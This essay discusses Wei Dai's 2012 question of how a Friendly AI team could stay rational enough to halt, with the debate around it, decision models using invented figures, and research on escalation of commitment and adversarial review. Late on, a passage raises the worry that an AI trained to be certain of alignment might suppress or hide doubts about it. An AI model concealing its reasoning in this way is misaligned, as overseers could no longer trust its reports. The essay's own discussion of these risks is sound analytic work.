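# Wei Dai's question: how can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?

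## The question and the argument behind it

*How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* is a short post that Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, published on the discussion site LessWrong on 16 May 2012. A Friendly AI (FAI) is a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, that has been successfully designed to have goals that are good for humanity. Some people on LessWrong wanted to build one. Dai doubted that they should, and his post considered a more modest proposal to assemble a team that would find out whether the project is feasible and safe, then decide whether to go on. He worried that the team might be unable to conclude that it should stop, or to act on that conclusion.

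Dai had done technical work himself. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he announced an early version of Crypto++, a library of cryptographic code, in 1995, and in 1998 he proposed b-money, a digital currency that the bitcoin white paper later cited. In 2009 he introduced on LessWrong what became updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the best overall policy instead of first revising its beliefs and then choosing.

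### The institute and its plan

Dai addressed the post to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute was founded in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, was its leading thinker. The "Singularity" in its name is the point at which smarter-than-human minds begin to determine what happens next. The institute's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out Yudkowsky's idea.

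By 2012, a key part of the institute's strategy was to work towards hosting its own FAI team. It wanted a very small group and hoped to find members among winners of mathematics and programming olympiads rather than among employees of Google or IBM. In September 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, still thought it was years away from recruiting the team.

The case for having such a team assumed a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do the range of intellectual work that people do. Giving an AGI good goals is a problem on top of making it work, so people who ignore that problem can expect to finish first. They would build an Unfriendly AI (UFAI), a superintelligent AI whose goals are not good for humanity. A sincere attempt at FAI could also produce a UFAI by getting the goals wrong, and most of Dai's argument depends on this possibility.

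The main rival plan was intelligence amplification, which meant raising human intelligence by biological or technical means and leaving FAI to the smarter people who resulted. Yudkowsky argued that deliberately holding off from FAI could help only in a small range of possible situations, and would make no difference or do harm in a much larger range. He did not claim to be sure that FAI was easier or safer than intelligence amplification.

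### Why Dai thought the attempt a bad bet

Dai's post opens by repeating his earlier argument that building FAI on Yudkowsky's ideas looks infeasible, and that the attempt raises the risk of UFAI without adding much to the chance of a good outcome. He concludes that people should look for a good Singularity by other means. The earlier post is most probably *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, from 13 July 2011, which makes the same case in nearly the same terms.

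He wrote there that the chance of success was low even with unlimited money, and he tried to explain this intuition by comparing the minimum intelligence needed to build an FAI with the minimum needed to build a UFAI. Humans seem barely clever enough to build a UFAI, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the two minimums were the same. He also assumed that the risk of building a UFAI by accident first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, because dull builders produce nothing dangerous and very able ones presumably foresee the danger. Present-day humans would then be uncomfortably close to the level where the risk is highest.

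One commenter objected that inventions take knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates, so a species that can build windmills may eventually build space shuttles given enough time. Dai replied by restricting the question to the next hundred years at most, since amplified humans or uploads (computer emulations of human brains) would probably arrive by then. This saves the argument by turning it into a claim that Friendly AI takes longer to build than unfriendly AI, which no longer requires a fixed limit on what humans can do.

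Dai countered Yudkowsky's "small region" with a case he found plausible. If UFAI is about as hard as amplification and FAI is much harder than both, then working on FAI draws resources away from amplification and helps UFAI come first. Commenters on the post suggested other ways that FAI work could lead to UFAI. Ideas and code could leak to AGI builders who care little about Friendliness, a visible FAI project could prompt competitive people to start their own, and the FAI builders may produce a UFAI themselves.

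As for the "other means", the 2011 post mentions cloning or embryo selection to produce more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, who would take up FAI as adults. In *Modest Superintelligences* (March 2012), Dai went further and proposed that a government clone von Neumann-level people in very large numbers and raise them to work together on a common goal. Both plans require somebody to make sure that the new geniuses want to reduce the risk from AI and do not simply speed AI up, a problem that a commenter on the 2011 post noticed.

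### "Too early to decide"

People at the institute had a reply to this, which Dai presented fairly. They held that even if the best current estimate is that trying to build FAI raises the risk, that estimate may well be wrong, and further work could show that it is. Yudkowsky's design and other approaches should therefore be seriously investigated before anyone decides whether to go ahead or give up. Dai understood this to be the standard view inside the institute, though possibly not Yudkowsky's, and Carl Shulman, a researcher employed there, later gave him a version of it.

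The reply is a good one, because in ordinary decision theory free information cannot make an agent worse off on average, since the agent can ignore anything useless. But the theorem assumes that the agent responds correctly to what it learns. Dai accepted the reply except on this point, arguing that investigating FAI is itself risky if the investigators are not fully rational. The question is then how rational such a team is likely to be, and whether that is enough for the benefits to outweigh the harms. "Sane enough" in the title has no more exact meaning than this.

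Wei Dai had raised the question in one line in April, in a thread collecting questions for Muehlhauser's series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He asked, "How can we be sure a Friendly AI development team will be sane", and explained in brackets that he meant free of overconfidence, biases such as sunk costs, and too much attachment to being an FAI builder. He included it as an extra item and wanted people to discuss other questions first, beginning with how hard FAI is. In May he gave it its own post, which added a danger missing from the April list, that of a breakaway team.

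### Four ways for the team to fail

An overconfident team overrates its own abilities, and so overrates the feasibility and safety of its design. It then builds a machine whose goals contain a mistake that nobody on the team has seen. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled a period when he had accepted Friendly AI as something to think about but did not emotionally believe that failure was possible, much as a teenager without a seat belt does not really believe in car accidents. He corrected that mistake, but a team that corrects it only after switching on a superintelligence is too late. Dai later gave a reason to expect overconfidence even from careful people. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (August 2013), he argued that, judging by past attempts at philosophical problems, a future team is very unlikely to have complete and correct solutions to all the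 ones it needs to solve.

The sunk cost fallacy is continuing a project because of what one has already put into it. A team studying whether FAI is feasible is exposed to this fallacy because it has to develop a good deal of FAI theory to find out, and giving up then feels like throwing that theory away. More thorough work therefore gives the team better grounds for a verdict, but also a stronger pull towards concluding that FAI is feasible.

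Status and identity could also bias the team's judgment. Dai explained in the comments that by "feasibility team" he meant an FAI research team instructed to keep re-evaluating feasibility and safety as it worked, not an outside panel that would report and disband. The members themselves would decide whether to give up, and giving up would end their standing as FAI researchers. Even if nobody suppressed a known danger, they could follow up encouraging results a little harder than discouraging ones, until a design that should have failed its review passed.

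Breakaway teams can form even after a team correctly decides to give up, if members who disagree leave to start their own AGI projects with what they have learned. How dangerous that knowledge is depends on how much of FAI theory is really AGI theory. According to an answer in the LessWrong discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* (SIAI is the institute's older abbreviation), Yudkowsky told an audience that building FAI mostly takes a rigorous understanding of AGI, with rather little that is specific to Friendliness. He was reluctant to release such work for that reason, but keeping it from outsiders doesn't stop a departing member from using it. A commenter under the 2011 post suggests keeping to topics of little use to a UFAI builder, such as metaethics, and counts logical uncertainty and, to a lesser extent, decision theory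 as "dual use". It is hard to see how a team could judge the feasibility of a whole design without those dual-use topics.

The risk also grows with team size. If each of ten members independently has a one in two hundred chance of breaking away after a decision to stop, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%.

The post does not mention groupthink, which many readers would probably have put first. The breakaway team is nearly the opposite failure, since it comes from too little deference to the group, and a remedy for one could easily make the other worse. Dai offered no solution, writing that he had few good ideas about how to answer his question and hoped that the institute's staff and other readers would supply some.

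### How much error a study can afford

Dai put no numbers on any of this. The model below is an illustration and not his, and the figures in it are invented, but it gives an idea of how sane "enough" might have to be:

Value of investigating = p·d·B − (1 − p)·f·H − c

Here p is the chance that FAI is worth attempting. If it is, d is the chance that the team recognises this, and B is the benefit of going ahead. If it is not, f is the chance that somebody goes ahead anyway, and H is the harm. The downside of the study itself is c, which must include salaries and any help the study gives to other AGI projects. Not investigating has a value of zero.

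If p = 0.1, d = 0.9, B = H = 100 and c = 2, the first term is 9, and subtracting c leaves 7. The harm term is 90f, so the study is worth doing only if f is below 7/90, or about 7.8%. If the team wrongly decides to go ahead 3% of the time, the study is still worth 4.3. But if there is also a 5% chance of a breakaway when the team rightly decides to stop, f rises to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 7.9%. The study's value is then slightly below zero, so on these figures a team that judges correctly 97% of the time is not sane enough if it cannot also hold together.

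An optimistic team that always says "go" has a perfect d of 1, but its f is also 1, which makes the study worth −82. The highest acceptable f also depends heavily on p, rising from only 2.6% at p = 0.05 to nearly 36% at p = 0.3. Somebody has to estimate p before the study starts, with the same biases that the team would have. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (August 2012), Dai concluded that he could not trust any of the critics of FAI, himself included, and that he did not think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better at reasoning their way to the right answer.

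### Nesov's case for going ahead

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent LessWrong contributor, agreed with Dai that the chance of building FAI before somebody built a UFAI was tiny, but he wanted to encourage open research to increase it. He distinguished the risk of a UFAI within a given number of years from the risk of never getting an FAI, and argued that research may raise the first while lowering the second. He recalled estimating the risk of never solving FAI at about 95% if people worked on it before brain emulation arrived and 97% if they did not. He gave no derivation, and a two-point gap between two such guesses is not very reliable. On his numbers, though, early research raises the chance of success from 3% to 5%, which is a large relative improvement.

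Dai answered that he too was talking about the chance of winning eventually. He argued that open FAI research makes a UFAI more likely to come first, which reduces the chance of winning later through uploads or amplified humans. Nesov called this later chance the "second round" and agreed that it makes sense to sacrifice the first round if it is nearly hopeless and the second is not. But he thought the second round was nearly hopeless too, since the risk of UFAI keeps growing in the meantime and a careful project would still have to win the race for the new technology. Another commenter, who admitted to writing from strong emotion, objected to the whole trade, arguing that long-term effects are too unpredictable to weigh against nearer losses. This commenter wanted research halted until its supporters had reached agreement with Dai or others who had reservations.

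In the model, this disagreement is about the size of H. Setting H equal to B assumes that the world has roughly an even chance of a good outcome without any FAI attempt, provided that a failed FAI is no worse than any other way of losing (Dai came to doubt that). If the chance without an attempt is 30%, H falls to about 43 against a B of 100, and the study is worthwhile with an f of up to 18%. If the chance is Nesov's 3%, H is about 3, and the study is worthwhile even if the team wrongly goes ahead every time. The team's sanity matters as much as Dai thought only if the world has a substantial chance of a good outcome without the team's attempt.

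## Choosing people who can stop, and knowing when an answer is right

In 2011, the year before Dai's post, Carl Shulman thought that with abundant funding the institute could recruit a team of fairly competent researchers from people he already knew, with doctorates from the top computer science programmes or one-in-100,000 results in mathematics contests. He was less confident that it could recruit world-class talent on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which had 21 present or future Nobel laureates. Dai asked him an early version of the question in his post, which was how talented a team would need to be before its attempt at FAI did more good than harm.

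Shulman doubted that talent was the right thing to focus on, since more talented people are more likely to achieve bad outcomes as well as good ones. He would give more weight to epistemic rationality (skill at forming accurate beliefs), motives, which he would investigate with background checks, and the institution's culture. He thought the team should first test whether a robust theory of Friendliness is tractable and develop that theory before writing code, starting with the problems least related to AGI. If a credible team came together, he planned to influence who joined it and what information they saw, and to pick people who were ready to re-evaluate the project.

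Dai then asked Shulman to suppose that all of this had gone as well as possible. Shulman answered that the team would then adopt very high standards of proof and recognise its own limits and biases, and that much of the probability Dai gave to UFAI should move to "null", where the team builds nothing. He explained that a main purpose of having a small team was that it could abandon a design it could not show to be safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". Shulman described this as a target in putting the team together, not a guarantee.

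So Shulman had described what a well-chosen team would do, because Dai had asked him to assume one. Choosing it is a separate problem.

### Muehlhauser's criteria

Luke Muehlhauser took up that problem in June 2012, in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. He wanted people with roughly the mathematical ability needed to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, who were also trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, deeply committed to reducing AI risk and unusually rational. He wanted trustworthiness and commitment partly for security. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that most FAI work is general AI work, so a member who left for Google or a hedge fund could take dangerous knowledge with them.

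He thought there might be almost no people on Earth who met all the criteria, so the institute would have to create some. It would start with people who had the mathematical ability, which he considered the hardest trait to change, and train them in rationality and AI risk. It would then select the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those who became deeply committed, and try them out for three months.

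Dai disagreed with several of the criteria. He argued that a highly rational person would currently be very uncertain about morality and so might not seem altruistic. He took Yudkowsky's apparent certainty about utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise everyone's total welfare, as evidence against Yudkowsky's rationality. He thought the institute should prefer a more rational candidate to a more altruistic one. A commenter replied that this surely depends on how large the two differences are. Dai didn't accept even that, because he might share more values with the less altruistic candidate. This is a fair point about people whose values may end up in a superintelligence, but it means that two sensible people could disagree about whom to hire even if they agreed about every candidate's character.

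He also thought that commitment should stay open to revision. The right person would believe that reducing AI risk is probably the best thing to work on, but would be ready to change course on new evidence or theory. Muehlhauser wanted deep commitment to keep people from leaving for money, and it probably does. But it doesn't prevent a breakaway team, whose members leave because they are more committed than the colleagues who decided to stop. Muehlhauser did ask for commitment to reducing risk and not to building FAI, but somebody who believes that FAI is the only way to reduce the risk would see no difference between the two.

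Dai's last major objection was about philosophy. As he understood the plan, the team would have one philosophically minded member like Yudkowsky, and the rest would be mathematicians. He asked how the others would catch that person's mistakes. He wrote that if the institute couldn't recruit a second such person, that was enough reason not to build an FAI team. He would have preferred a split closer to half and half, and members who strongly suspected that every idea has flaws.

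The institute could look for mathematicians through Olympiads, which are standardised and fairly good at identifying ability. Commenters disagreed about how much a medal predicts, and a chemistry medallist recalled that two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". Nobody in the discussion knew of a similar test for philosophical talent, let alone for the willingness to give up a project.

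### What kind of rationality to select for

A commenter on Dai's 2012 post pointed out that the institute would want people who understand FAI deeply but are unlikely to become attached to being FAI researchers, and that these two requirements are in tension. Such understanding usually takes years of work on the subject, and that work produces the attachment. Screening hard for detachment would therefore remove many of the people best able to judge a design.

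The discussion also lacked a good account of what "more rational" means, or of which mental traits vary together. Another commenter suggested that several things could vary separately: how rational a person is at their best and on average, how rare and how bad their lapses are, how many contexts their rationality works in, and how independent their mistakes are of other people's. Peak rationality helps find a subtle flaw in a design, but once a team has decided to stop, every member has to keep respecting that decision, including on bad days. A third participant thought that a researcher who is perfectly rational 99% of the time but has occasional fits of rage might be more dangerous than a stable colleague with a slightly lower average. Several people suspected that biases about status would do the most damage.

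Lapses are also the hardest of these things to select against. Suppose (the figures are invented) that some researchers each have a serious lapse on one working day in a thousand. A three-month trial like Muehlhauser's, about 60 working days, would expose only about 6% of them. Over a ten-year project of 2,500 working days, about 92% would have at least one lapse. A trial mostly measures how good people are on ordinary days, when they know someone is assessing them.

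### Proofs of safety that turn out to be wrong

Even a team that is able to stop will go ahead with a design it wrongly believes to be safe. Dai made this point in reply to Shulman in 2011. He was afraid that a team would prove a design safe and later find an error in the proof, or find that the proof was valid but used the wrong formal definition of safety. He had often seen this happen in cryptography.

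A typical security proof in cryptography shows that any attacker of a specified kind who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that everyone believes to be hard. The proof covers only that kind of attacker. Dai returned to the comparison in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (December 2025), where he recalled widely used "provably secure" algorithms and protocols that turned out years later to be insecure because an assumption in the proof was wrong, for example about what the attacker is allowed to do. Those proofs were public, and the whole research community had reasons to look for flaws. A small team working fast and in secret would not have that help. Dai could speak from experience, as the review article on provable security that he recommended to Shulman cites W. Dai's attack on the SSH2 protocol.

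One commenter wondered why cryptography was the right comparison, since proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail less often. Dai guessed at two reasons. People can test an algorithm and discard it before anyone tries to prove a false claim about it, and correctness is easier to define than security. Friendliness looked worse to him than security in both respects. A mechanical proof checker would catch errors in the reasoning, but it would not detect a bad definition of Friendliness.

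Another commenter in the 2011 discussion was less worried. This person claimed to know "when I understand something and when I yet don't", and so put the chance of a UFAI from a team of similar people very low. Shulman's team would need this quality, but the commenter admitted that it seems harder to test for than ability. An overconfident person would also claim to have it.

A commenter on the 2012 post proposed building up to superintelligence in stages, with each stage formally proving the next one safe, because the final system would be too advanced for any human to understand directly. People would then only have to check the first stage themselves. But if the definition of "safe" contained a mistake, every later stage would preserve it, even if all the proofs were correct. Another commenter, while making a different point, imagined an AI that is Friendly except that it gives 5% more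 weight to people with an even number of letters in their names. If the first definition accidentally included that rule, the superintelligence would follow it too.

### The record of philosophy

Dai generalised this worry in August 2013. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* begins from Shulman's remark about very high standards of proof and asks how any team could reach them. An FAI design rests on many philosophical assumptions, explicit or not, and some of them may become permanent governing principles of a new reality. Yet philosophers have agreed on a final answer to virtually no significant problem. Dai took his rule for when to use the outside view from Yudkowsky, who recommended it for problems with similar causes, where people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common.

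One objection is that the record suffers from a selection effect, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once it is solved. Dai answered that the problems that left philosophy were generally ones whose proposed solutions people can check by mathematical proof or experiment. The problems in FAI don't seem to be like that. The objector replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will be easy. This is true, but it gives a team no reason to be confident that its own will be easy.

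Yudkowsky's main reply was that hard philosophical problems are not hard in the way that predicting a protein's structure is. Once people had cleared up their confusion, he expected the answers to fit on a page or less. Dai pointed out that the answer to P = NP, an open question in computer science, fits in a single bit. An answer's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find or justify. A mathematician can settle a question with a proof, but Dai didn't think anyone knew how to justify a philosophical answer that way. People can only gain confidence in such an answer slowly, by trying and failing to find holes in it or a better alternative.

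Yudkowsky also denied that he could infer much about his own chances from the failures of philosophers, because their ways of thinking and approaching a problem seemed to him completely unlike anything he would try. He did regard the AI researcher Gary Drescher as similar to himself. He would have been nervous if even Drescher alone had used Yudkowsky's methods for decades on one of the open problems in FAI without success.

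Dai replied that he was afraid Yudkowsky would solve the problems incorrectly while thinking he had solved them correctly, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Yudkowsky used to say that he had solved metaethics, the question of what values and morality are, and Dai had found the solution so unsatisfactory that he wrote several posts against it. Dai also asked about the inventors of Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, formal ideals of rational choice and of prediction. Both ideas looked very good at first, and their inventors failed to notice problems that others found later.

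I find the appeal to a different way of thinking weak, because any philosopher could make it about all the others.

 The inventors of Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction are a much closer comparison, since they worked formally, as Yudkowsky meant to.

Paul Christiano, a research associate of MIRI, questioned whether a good outcome requires solving such problems at all. He suggested that people could build machines that pursue what we would have chosen if we had thought longer, including machines that leave their owners in control and able to make further choices. Whether an AI does this seemed to him mostly an empirical question, though hard to test. He also argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step. He asked Dai to name one hard philosophical problem that people must solve before human-level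 AGI arrives.

Dai said he couldn't give a single example, because he expected each design to have its own problems. For Christiano's approach, they would include working out what "thought longer" and "remain in control" mean when an AGI inevitably influences people's options and choices. Finding the security holes in a program is also an empirical question that is hard to test, and he saw little reason for optimism there. Christiano answered that people can accomplish something without defining it formally, and that Dai was very confident for someone relying on intuition and a few unrepresentative examples.

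Christiano has the better case on definitions, since people keep control of many things they cannot define. The history of philosophy is strong evidence against a design that fixes its assumptions forever, but much weaker evidence against his approach, which lets people change their minds and correct mistakes. Dai's main objection to Christiano, though, was about competition. He thought that people with short planning horizons or simple values would deploy each new AI capability without waiting for a way to control it, and would gradually outgrow those who waited. He thought only a singleton, a single power able to enforce decisions worldwide, could prevent this. He may be right, but a saner team would not help with this problem.

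### Dai's doubts about the critics

Somebody has to judge whether a team is rational enough, and Dai was not sure that outsiders could. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* he listed what critics wanted in place of an FAI team. Their suggestions ranged from computer security and better laws to uploading, intelligence amplification, mainstream AGI research and forgetting about the Singularity altogether. Ideal reasoners should not disagree like this, he wrote, so most of the suggestions probably owed something to bias. (Commenters objected that the principle holds only under strong assumptions, and that people with different values can reasonably prefer different plans.)

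Dai had noticed that he tended to start out too optimistic about a technology and become more pessimistic as he learned the details, which left him most hopeful about the technologies he knew least. This had happened with the cypherpunks' plan to change society through cryptography, which he gave up on after inventing some of the key pieces himself. His preference for uploading and intelligence amplification could come from the same bias.

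A commenter defended the critics with a small model, which shows that critics can be right that a plan is bad while disagreeing about what is best. In the model there are 10,000 possible research topics and three critics, each with a shortlist of ten that is certain to include the right one. The three shortlists cover at most 28 topics, so all three critics will almost certainly reject a wrong topic picked at random. Yet if each critic chooses a favourite at random from their shortlist, the chance that all three choose the right one is only one in a thousand.

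Dai replied that people's answers are so noisy that they are virtually useless, and that he had never meant their disagreement to vindicate FAI. People disagree even about whether a given approach does good or harm, and averaging their opinions won't help if their biases are systematic. The model assumes that every critic's shortlist contains the right answer, which Dai doubted.

He has since applied the same suspicion to his own scepticism. In *Wei Dai's Shortform* he described LessWrong as a place where people gain status by pointing out where others have been careless, and gave as an example his own repeated accusations that Yudkowsky and academic philosophers were overconfident.

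### Later views on philosophical competence

Those accusations have broadened over the years. Dai came to think that philosophers in general underestimate how difficult philosophy is, since they propose new solutions with high confidence and rarely attack their own ideas. Two academic philosophers who answered him disagreed about how often their colleagues change their minds. One thought it happens more often than it appears to, because few people want to publish or read a bare retraction. This philosopher's examples were Hilary Putnam, who was famous for reversing his positions, and Wesley Salmon, who gave up his account of causal explanation after another philosopher produced counterexamples. The other suspected that few researchers decide their approach was wrong and abandon the project for that reason.

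In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (November 2025), Dai explained why he thought overconfidence is harder to correct in philosophy than in cryptography. As an intern, he had to break a random number generator that someone in another department had invented and wanted to put in a product. Though he had no experience in that kind of codebreaking, he quickly found a clean attack, and the inventor gave up. Many experiences like this teach cryptographers to distrust their own ideas. Philosophy has hardly any clean attacks. A critic can usually show only that an idea has a strange implication, which the idea's defender can simply accept.

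Dai wanted people to stop being confident enough in metaethical theories to build highly consequential systems on them, though he didn't object to inventing such theories. He suggested that designers of safety schemes explain why the outcome would be acceptable under each plausible philosophical position. If they can't, they should tell their bosses, governments and the public so, and support a pause in AI development. A commenter objected that cryptography has well-tested algorithms to fall back on, whereas no metaethical theory is free of known problems. The difference is real, and it makes Dai's advice much harder to follow, because an engineer who gives up a homemade cipher can immediately use a standard one.

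By this time Dai was also asking about the competence of AIs. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his list of neglected problems, includes the need for AI to be philosophically competent if it is to help with safety research. But *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* suggests that an AI trained to be certain that it should align with humans might suppress any reasoning that raised doubts about this, or might have the doubts and hide them. A human team that relied on such an AI to check its philosophy would have a reviewer with a bias much like the attachment Dai feared in FAI researchers.

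### Whether MIRI stopped

In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Shulman's prediction had held up well in MIRI's case. MIRI did several years of confidential research, possibly in an attempt to build an aligned AI, realised that it wasn't going to work, and changed course, which he considered a "halt, melt, and catch fire". *What Just Happened*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, similarly defended MIRI, arguing that its plan failed gracefully because the first step was to understand the foundations of agency rather than spend a lot of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood.

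Dai was not reassured. He thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had been far from working, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world. Another participant agreed that Yudkowsky had been overconfident about finding solutions, but saw no sign that he would have mistaken a failed solution for a real one. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had once said he would not flinch from trying to solve all the philosophical problems of FAI by himself, and that in that case nobody else on the team could have told him he was wrong.

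MIRI's change of course is good evidence that a committed group can give up years of work, which one would not expect from Dai's remarks about sunk costs. But its researchers could see that they had not succeeded. A flaw that nobody on the team can see is a harder case. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a problem illegible if it is obscure or lies in a common blind spot, so that leaders are likely to deploy an AI before the problem is solved. MIRI never had a design that looked finished, so we can't tell from its record whether it would have stopped for such a problem.

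## Separate reviewers, opposed teams and independent repeats

One commenter on Dai's 2012 post preferred social mechanisms to searching for more rational people. Another noted that it is hard to measure how many of a person's biases have been eliminated. A well-designed organisation, however, might prevent one member's lapse from doing harm. Commenters suggested several mechanisms, mostly in a sentence or two each, and some of these have long been used in other fields.

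### A feasibility team that never builds

Dai had assumed that the same people would judge whether FAI was feasible and then build it. A commenter on *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* asked whether that was necessary. If one group studied feasibility, reported and disbanded, the commenter argued, its members would have no career as FAI builders to protect and less reason to defend sunk costs. Dai agreed about the careers but could not see what else the separation would add, and thought the extra resources probably had better uses. The commenter replied that the money might not be available for those other uses, because donors like Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator who worried that FAI research was too dangerous, might pay for a separate review but not for a better FAI team.

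The classic evidence for separating the two jobs is an experiment on escalation of commitment. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had business students play an executive who gives $10 million of research funding to one of a company's two divisions. The students then read how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between them. Those who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money into the same division if it had done badly, but 46.0% if it had done well. The effect was weaker among students who took over somebody else's choice.

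Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) used Staw's case materials but changed the investment to advertising or product design. In seven comparisons with 365 students who had all made the first choice themselves, the average reinvestment was 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. Armstrong and his colleagues also pointed out that Staw's students never had enough information to tell which investment was better, so backing the failing division was not clearly a mistake.

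In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave the research-funding case to 365 Polish speakers and varied who had made the first choice. This made no detectable difference, and people gave more to the division that was doing better. This version left out a step in which Staw's responsible students briefly justified their choice, which could matter if defending a decision is what commits people to it. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

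Studies of real organisations are more encouraging. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted write-offs of bad loans. Write-offs did not predict turnover, so the bad loans had probably not driven the executives out. Kenneth Dunegan found conditional support for separating first and later decisions in another working organisation. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some lenders resisted downgrading a risky borrower because a downgrade would bring this intervention, and they became more committed to that borrower. FAI researchers could likewise avoid review by describing a doubtful result as promising.

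*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports the most awkward finding for this safeguard. In two experiments, people who had chosen a project tended to stick with it because they liked it more, and responsibility had no further effect. Participants who had inherited a project they favoured reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. In 2012, most people who knew enough to judge an FAI design probably hoped FAI would work, so a separate team of them would have kept much of the bias that separation was meant to remove.

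Dai was also right to worry about the drawbacks. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* notes that outside oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and have adverse effects. Here, one such effect is that the reviewers also have to learn the dangerous theory. If each person who knows it has a one-in-two-hundred chance of breaking away, as assumed earlier, going from ten people to twenty raises the chance that at least one of them will from about 5% to 9.5%.

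### Testers against programmers

Another commenter asked why the team should not include people whose entire job was to catch its mistakes, and linked to Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 *Fast Company* article. The article describes the 260 people who produced the space shuttle's on-board software. Programmers and verifiers had separate bosses. The programmers were told to deliver code in which the verifiers would find no flaws, and the verifiers were told to find as many as they could.

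The programmers even began their own formal inspections to beat the verifiers, who complained about losing testing time. Together, the two groups found 85% of errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before NASA received the program. The last three versions of the 420,000-line program had one error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. By Fishman's figures, commercial programs of similar complexity would have had 5,000.

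Fishman plainly admired the group, but an official expert review also thought well of its methods. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) calls the development and checking processes generally well thought out, though it criticises the shuttle's contractors for inconsistent coding guidelines. When IBM, which then ran the group, found an error, it looked for similar ones elsewhere and, where necessary, changed the reviews that should have caught it. In one example from Fishman, a rounding error stopped the shuttle's robot arm in training software, and a search turned up eight similar pieces of code. Seven were harmless, but the eighth pointed the main antenna and could have cut off communication with the ground.

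An FAI team could copy the rivalry, which is a good remedy for overconfidence because it gives somebody a reason to prove the designers wrong. The verifiers' resources would be harder to copy. The specification was 40,000 pages long, and a 6,366-line change to add satellite navigation had its own 2,500 pages. The group also had records of every error from almost 20 years and a budget of $35 million a year, or about $83 for each line of the program. The verifiers could argue that the requirements were wrong, but NASA at least knew what it wanted a shuttle to do. Nobody has a comparable specification of Friendliness, and a team that gets one attempt at a superintelligence cannot learn from eleven earlier versions.

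A commenter who had worked on heavily checked software projects tried to sketch such a structure for FAI. Teams would take progressively smaller parts of the problem, each with its own coders and testers, and an "overteam" would decide what to do when a part turned out to be intractable. The overteam could put the whole project on hold, so the plan at least makes someone responsible for deciding whether to stop. The overteam would need validators, and the commenter thought someone should probably check their work too. The commenter added that someone else ought to validate the plan itself before its author assumed it was correct.

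### One team for and one against

Another commenter thought it might be enough, for a feasibility study, to assign one team to prove a design feasible and another to disprove it, perhaps swapping roles partway through. If the teams worked separately and still agreed in both their reasoning and their verdict, the commenter would count this as weak evidence that they were rational. The arrangement addresses researchers' tendency to follow up good news harder than bad, since one team would have to follow up the bad news.

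Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that assigned dissent works much less well than sincere dissent. In one of them, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case with other group members whose arguments were all scripted. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low, while a third, person B, either agreed as well or argued for a high sum. When B dissented, either this was B's true opinion or the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the devil's advocate seemed mainly to make them think of more support for what they already believed.

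Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. Sincere dissent did better than a devil's advocate, even one known to hold the position they were assigned to argue. So playing the role seems to weaken an argument, whatever the person playing it believes.

Assigned opposition can be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared 25 groups on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a counter-plan, but they took longer. Proving and disproving teams look more like dialectical inquiry than devil's advocacy.

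The shuttle verifiers were also assigned their opposing role, and it worked very well, probably because a verifier can produce the flight scenario in which the code fails, and then his sincerity doesn't matter. Objections to the philosophical assumptions in an FAI design are rarely that conclusive, so much depends on whether the designers take the objector seriously. The team arguing against a design should therefore consist of people who really expect it to fail. Such people exist (Dai was one), but swapping the teams' roles would lose this advantage.

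### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two teams can also do the same work without being opponents. A commenter pointed out that publishers have two proofreaders check the same text, and that comparing their lists of errors gives an estimate of how many both missed.

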